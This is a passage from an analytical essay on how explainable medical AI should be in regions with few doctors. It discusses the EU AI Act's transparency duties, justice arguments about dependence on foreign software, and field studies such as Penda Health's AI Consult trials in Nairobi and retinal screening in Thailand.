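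This distinction is useful, but it relies heavily on the clinician. If a health worker has no further tests to check the software's answer, appealing to that person is in effect appealing to the software. Blackman and Veerapen themselves cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. Putting a human in charge ensures fairness only if that person has the knowledge, time and authority to disagree.

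They also argue mathematically that explainability reduces performance. Let *A* be all the algorithms that could do a task and *E* the explainable ones among them. Since *E* is part of *A*, the best algorithm in *E* cannot outperform the best in *A*. This is correct, but the two could be equally good. The argument also concerns the best *possible* algorithms, while a hospital chooses among those that someone has built. The success of Caruana's readable pneumonia model is consistent with the argument.

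### What practitioners gain from transparency

Most of these arguments concern what patients are owed. In *Critical Engagement* (2025, in the 2026 volume of *Philosophy & Technology*), Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu consider what transparency does for clinicians. They imagine a doctor who favors one treatment while an AI model recommends another. If the model is transparent, the doctor can see that the patient's ethnicity influenced the recommendation and investigate. The doctor may then discover a genetic risk they had overlooked, or find that the model made a mistake. If the model is opaque, the doctor must either reject advice that is probably better than their own judgment or follow it without knowing what was wrong with that judgment.

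Transparency can also teach practitioners. In another example from Lim and colleagues, a nurse suspects cardiac arrest but cannot say why, and a transparent model points to the patient's breathing pattern, which the nurse can watch for in the future. They expect practitioners who engage with a model's reasons to keep their skills and rely on the model less blindly.

Lim and colleagues do not conclude that medical AI must be transparent. The benefit of explanations is one reason for transparency, but greater accuracy may outweigh it, and it counts for less in an emergency, when nobody has time to study an explanation. It also depends on the quality of the explanation: only post-hoc methods that closely track the original model qualify, and Lim and colleagues leave open whether any such method exists for the most powerful models. They discuss a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in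 which explanations did not improve clinicians' results, and respond that designers should consult clinicians and hospitals should train them. That may help, but the case for the benefit then rests more on hoped-for improvements than on evidence about current tools.

If the hope is justified, it matters for regions with few experts. A transparent tool that taught nurses something about heart disease would make access to expertise slightly more equal, while an opaque one would leave them as dependent as before. A health ministry might then reasonably prefer a transparent model that finds slightly fewer cases, but it would need evidence that its nurses do learn from it.

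### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written part of an answer into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on high-risk systems. They include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which covers most diagnostic software. Three articles bear on explanation:

- *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, limits and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output.
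- *Article 14* requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for faults, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.
- *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organization that used certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them, if it significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

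Freyer and colleagues read these duties as requiring explainable models or post-hoc methods. That reading is contestable, partly because they quote the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The adopted text requires them to properly understand only the relevant ones, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". It mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account, but does not require anyone to supply them.

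Much depends on what it means to interpret an output. A doctor can in one sense interpret a score of 0.8 without any idea how the network produced it, if she knows that it means about eight in ten similar patients had the disease, and knows which patients the software was never tested on. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel used the word in much this way. But Article 13 covers the system's design as well as its instructions, and a strict regulator could decide that a bare score is never transparent enough. The Act allows Freyer and colleagues' reading but does not clearly require it. It also refers to what is appropriate and proportionate, which makes its standard less absolute than they suggest.

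Article 86 looks stronger, but it applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health services, but not diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The law therefore roughly follows the distinction between rationing and diagnosis, and gives a clearer right to explanation to people whom a system may have given low priority. Even they are entitled only to an explanation of the decision, which need not describe how the model works internally.

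Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the makers of medical AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Systems that follow the official standards count as complying with the law, so a standard on transparency could settle much of the argument about Article 13. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

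The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for AI-enabled medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations with an interest in independent tests, objects that exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. If the reform passes, the duty to make diagnostic software interpretable may depend more on device law than on Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act.

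## Standards for regions with few doctors: proposals and field evidence since 2023

Countries with few doctors may have to import both medical AI software and the rules for it, while the European Union writes its own rules. Nils Freyer and Hendrik Kempt, who wrote the justice paper with Saskia Nagel, addressed this problem in a 2023 chapter, *AI-DSS in healthcare and their power over health-insecure collectives*, in the collection *Justice in Global Health*, edited by Himani Bhakuni and Lucas Miotto. They ask who should decide how explainable medical AI has to be, and how communities that reject those requirements should get access to the technology.

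### Outside help and outside power

Freyer and Kempt argue that it is harder to help communities in need without global rules for AI. An aid agency, for example, might refuse to pay for software that no recognized authority has approved. But Freyer and Kempt also warn that global rules may subject the same communities to what they call the "neo-colonial world order". A district could, for instance, lose a useful tool because of a requirement it had no part in writing.

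Relational egalitarianism, the theory behind the chapter, treats domination as an injustice even when people have equal shares. A rural clinic could therefore have software as accurate as any city hospital's and still suffer an injustice if a foreign company or government decided what the software may do and when to withdraw it.

The collapse of Babylon Health shows that this kind of dependence can disrupt patients' care in ways that a more explainable symptom checker would not have prevented. The British company claimed to cover more than 20 million people in 17 countries with its AI symptom checker. In August 2023 it filed for bankruptcy in the United States and began winding down its services in Rwanda. According to the University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026), about 2.8 million people had their care disrupted overnight.

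Freyer and Kempt respond with their dual strategy of immediate help and support for independence. The two aims can conflict, since a subscription to foreign software may meet an immediate need while deepening dependence. Independence also needs a sensible definition, because few countries build their own MRI scanners and hardly anyone considers their health systems unjust for that reason. A reasonable minimum might be that a health ministry can test the software itself, change suppliers, and keep its clinics running if the software stops.

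### People who explain

Effoduh's *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on twenty months of fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa, where hardly any users of AI tools had received an explanation of how the tools worked. Some Kenyan herders used an app that diagnosed cattle from photographs. It often labeled their Boran and Sahiwal cows as undernourished, because these breeds are lean and the app's template of a healthy weight resembled heavier Western breeds. The herders suspected that the app did not suit their animals but could not confirm it.

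Effoduh proposes human "AI explainers", modeled on midwives or griots, the West African storytellers who preserve and interpret a community's history. A women's health organization in Tanzania already had people in this role. It used AI to interpret ultrasound videos for women who could not afford or reach a specialist center. Some of the women worried when the software flagged a problem without giving a reason, or changed its assessment between scans. The organization's staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the developers for training, then explained the measurements and their possible errors to the women in Swahili and told them when to seek a follow-up examination.

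The midwives gave patients roughly what Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel call interpretable output, although the model itself remained opaque. They could do so because the developers had told them about the tool's limits. Nobody had told the herders' technical helpers anything similar, and they could not explain the app's results either. Local explainers therefore seem a cheap way to raise the level of explanation in a poor region, but only if developers have to disclose which patients or cows their data came from.

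Maccaro (2026), in *Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism*, found a different problem in four field studies in Benin between 2016 and 2024. Nurses who sorted children with suspected malaria by urgency had access to imported mobile apps with built-in decision trees. They often set the apps' advice aside and relied on the parents' accounts, the child's earlier illnesses, recent travel and the season. The nurses thought the trees left out what mattered. Opacity was not the obstacle, because decision trees are among the most explainable kinds of software.

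Maccaro treats this non-use as a deliberate judgment and derives two principles from the fieldwork. *Technological subsidiarity* requires software to support human judgment rather than replace it. *Epistemic solidarity* requires developers and regulators to include local knowledge and patients' accounts when they build and govern software. Both are sensible, but the nurses' preference does not prove that children fared better without the apps, and a trial would be needed to find out.

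The Benin studies also complicate the choice of a local comparison. Nurses and technicians there often consult senior colleagues through WhatsApp groups, and rural clinics call on personal contacts in city hospitals. A regulator who applied a local relative standard would have to compare the software with both the nurse and the colleagues the nurse consults. Those colleagues may be able to give the reasons a doctor would give, so the standard could be much higher than the clinic's own staffing suggests.

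### Fewer specialists, more explanation

In *Framework for developing explainable artificial intelligence models for neglected tropical disease diagnosis*, Innocent, Innocent and Innocent (2026) conclude that explanation is especially important in regions with few doctors, which is nearly the opposite of the justice paper's conclusion. Neglected tropical diseases, such as leprosy and schistosomiasis, mostly affect poor populations, and about 1.5 billion people need treatment or prevention for them. Community health workers and laboratory technicians often make the diagnosis. They can rarely consult an expert, so a mistake may go unchallenged for a long time. Innocent and colleagues propose a seven-stage process in which developers build explanations in from the start, with heat maps and confidence scores, and then test the tool with frontline workers.

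*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* raised the same challenge to a local relative standard. The two positions conflict less if they concern different things. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel ask what patients can fairly demand, given the care they would otherwise get. Innocent and colleagues are mostly concerned with catching errors, which a clinic needs to do just as much even if its staff could never explain much.

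Whether an explanation helps health workers catch errors depends on the disease. If software reports schistosome eggs in a urine sample and marks them on the image, a technician who knows what the eggs look like can check the result in seconds. If it diagnoses leprosy from a photograph and highlights the patch of skin, the health worker learns only that the diagnosis was based on the patch, as they would expect. Innocent and colleagues warn that some explanations create an illusion of transparency, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework in practice.

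Their argument is still a good reason not to use a local relative standard as a safety rule. Where staff cannot check what an explanation points to, testing in similar clinics or a second reader elsewhere has to protect against mistakes.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

The case for accepting less explanation also assumes that the software improves on the care people can get now. Laboratory results do not establish this, as a study of a Google system in Thailand showed. The system looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that conditions there affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work.

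Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem partly because it can undermine efforts to make a model work outside the place where its developers built it. The Thai case supports this only in part, because an interpretable model can also fail on a badly lit photograph, and the researchers found the problem by watching nurses work rather than by examining the network.

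*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports better results from Thailand's national screening program. Among 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, the system was 94.7% accurate in detecting disease that threatens sight. But regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. The study shows that the software can work well in ordinary clinics when specialists also review the images. It provides less support for using the software without that review, although a clinic with an internet connection could also send its images to specialists.

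### Two studies in Nairobi

The best evidence on general care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added simple decision trees to its electronic records. Within a year, and with other improvements under way, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The trees covered only some common conditions, so Penda later added AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It reads the officer's notes during the visit but leaves every decision to the officer. It shows a green check mark, a yellow warning that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer has to read.

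Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025 (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda randomly gave about half of its officers the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period of the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

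These results are encouraging, but there are reasons for some caution. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The physicians judged written records, so a tool that improves note-taking could appear to improve care more than it does. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients.

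Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a stricter test of the tool's effect on patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital transfer, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

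Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, though Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of failures, and it could easily have missed a smaller reduction. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. Reviewers linked none of the six deaths and 27 hospitalizations to the tool, although a trial of this size could not rule out rare harms.

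The studies make it likely that AI Consult improves the decisions clinicians record, but they do not establish whether patients recover more often. They also test the tool under less severe shortages than the justice argument assumes. Penda's clinics have laboratories, pharmacies, regular audits and trained officers. In a district with none of these, the tool might do more good because there is more to improve, or less because nobody can carry out its advice.

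Research in Rwanda comes closer to such a district. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers and compared five language models' answers with those of local clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, cites a Rwandan comparison in which experts rated the models 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than clinicians on a five-point scale. The models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but still higher than the clinicians. Good answers to written questions are promising, but the Nairobi trial shows that better paperwork does not necessarily lead to a measurable change in patients' health.

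The trial also exposed a gap in oversight. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel wanted certifiers to vouch for software that doctors cannot explain, but Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope. Ethics committees and county authorities approved the research, and Penda itself had audited 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. That was responsible of Penda, but patients at a less careful company's clinic would have had no certifier to rely on.

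### A language model's written reasons

AI Consult seems to resolve the dispute over explanation easily, because it gives reasons in plain English. Penda instructs the model to return a color, a reason for it and a suggested action. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. A yellow box appeared with an instruction to check his heart because his heart rate was elevated. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

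A language model writes a rationale the same way it writes any other text, so the rationale may not describe what led to the warning. This hardly mattered to Njeri, because the boy's heart rate was high whatever had triggered the yellow box, and she could check it herself. In such a case, the written reason is useful because it points to evidence about the patient, even if it doesn't explain how the model produced the warning.

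If a local relative standard requires only that staff can give patients reasons as good as before, AI Consult probably meets it. The model's stated reasons may not reflect the real causes of its output, but the same is true of a clinical officer's reasons for a decision. However, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel also required an understanding of how the system's errors occur, and an invented rationale does not help with that. If the model rated chest pain as less urgent in women, it could still give a plausible medical reason in every case, and no officer would discover the pattern by reading those reasons.

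Written reasons also don't help the officer catch errors that the tool misses, because a green check mark gives the officer nothing to examine. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green.

Good reasons may not be enough to persuade people. The officers, like the women in Tanzania, seem to have needed a person as well as an explanation. In the 2026 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of them. Officers followed it fully in only 195 cases, and the experts considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified, so in at least 521 of those 716 cases the officer must have ignored some or all of the advice. The 2025 study found the same reluctance in its first month. After Penda made the tool faster and had respected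 colleagues coach the officers, the share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%.

The opposite danger is that staff believe a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories without written reasons. Fluent, assured wording might plausibly make people trust wrong advice even more, according to the review, but it reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

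That test matters most for regions with few doctors, because less experienced staff were the easiest to mislead. It would also be fairly simple to run. Before a clinic adopts a tool, its staff could work through invented cases in which some of the advice is wrong but confidently explained, and the health ministry could count how often they notice the errors.
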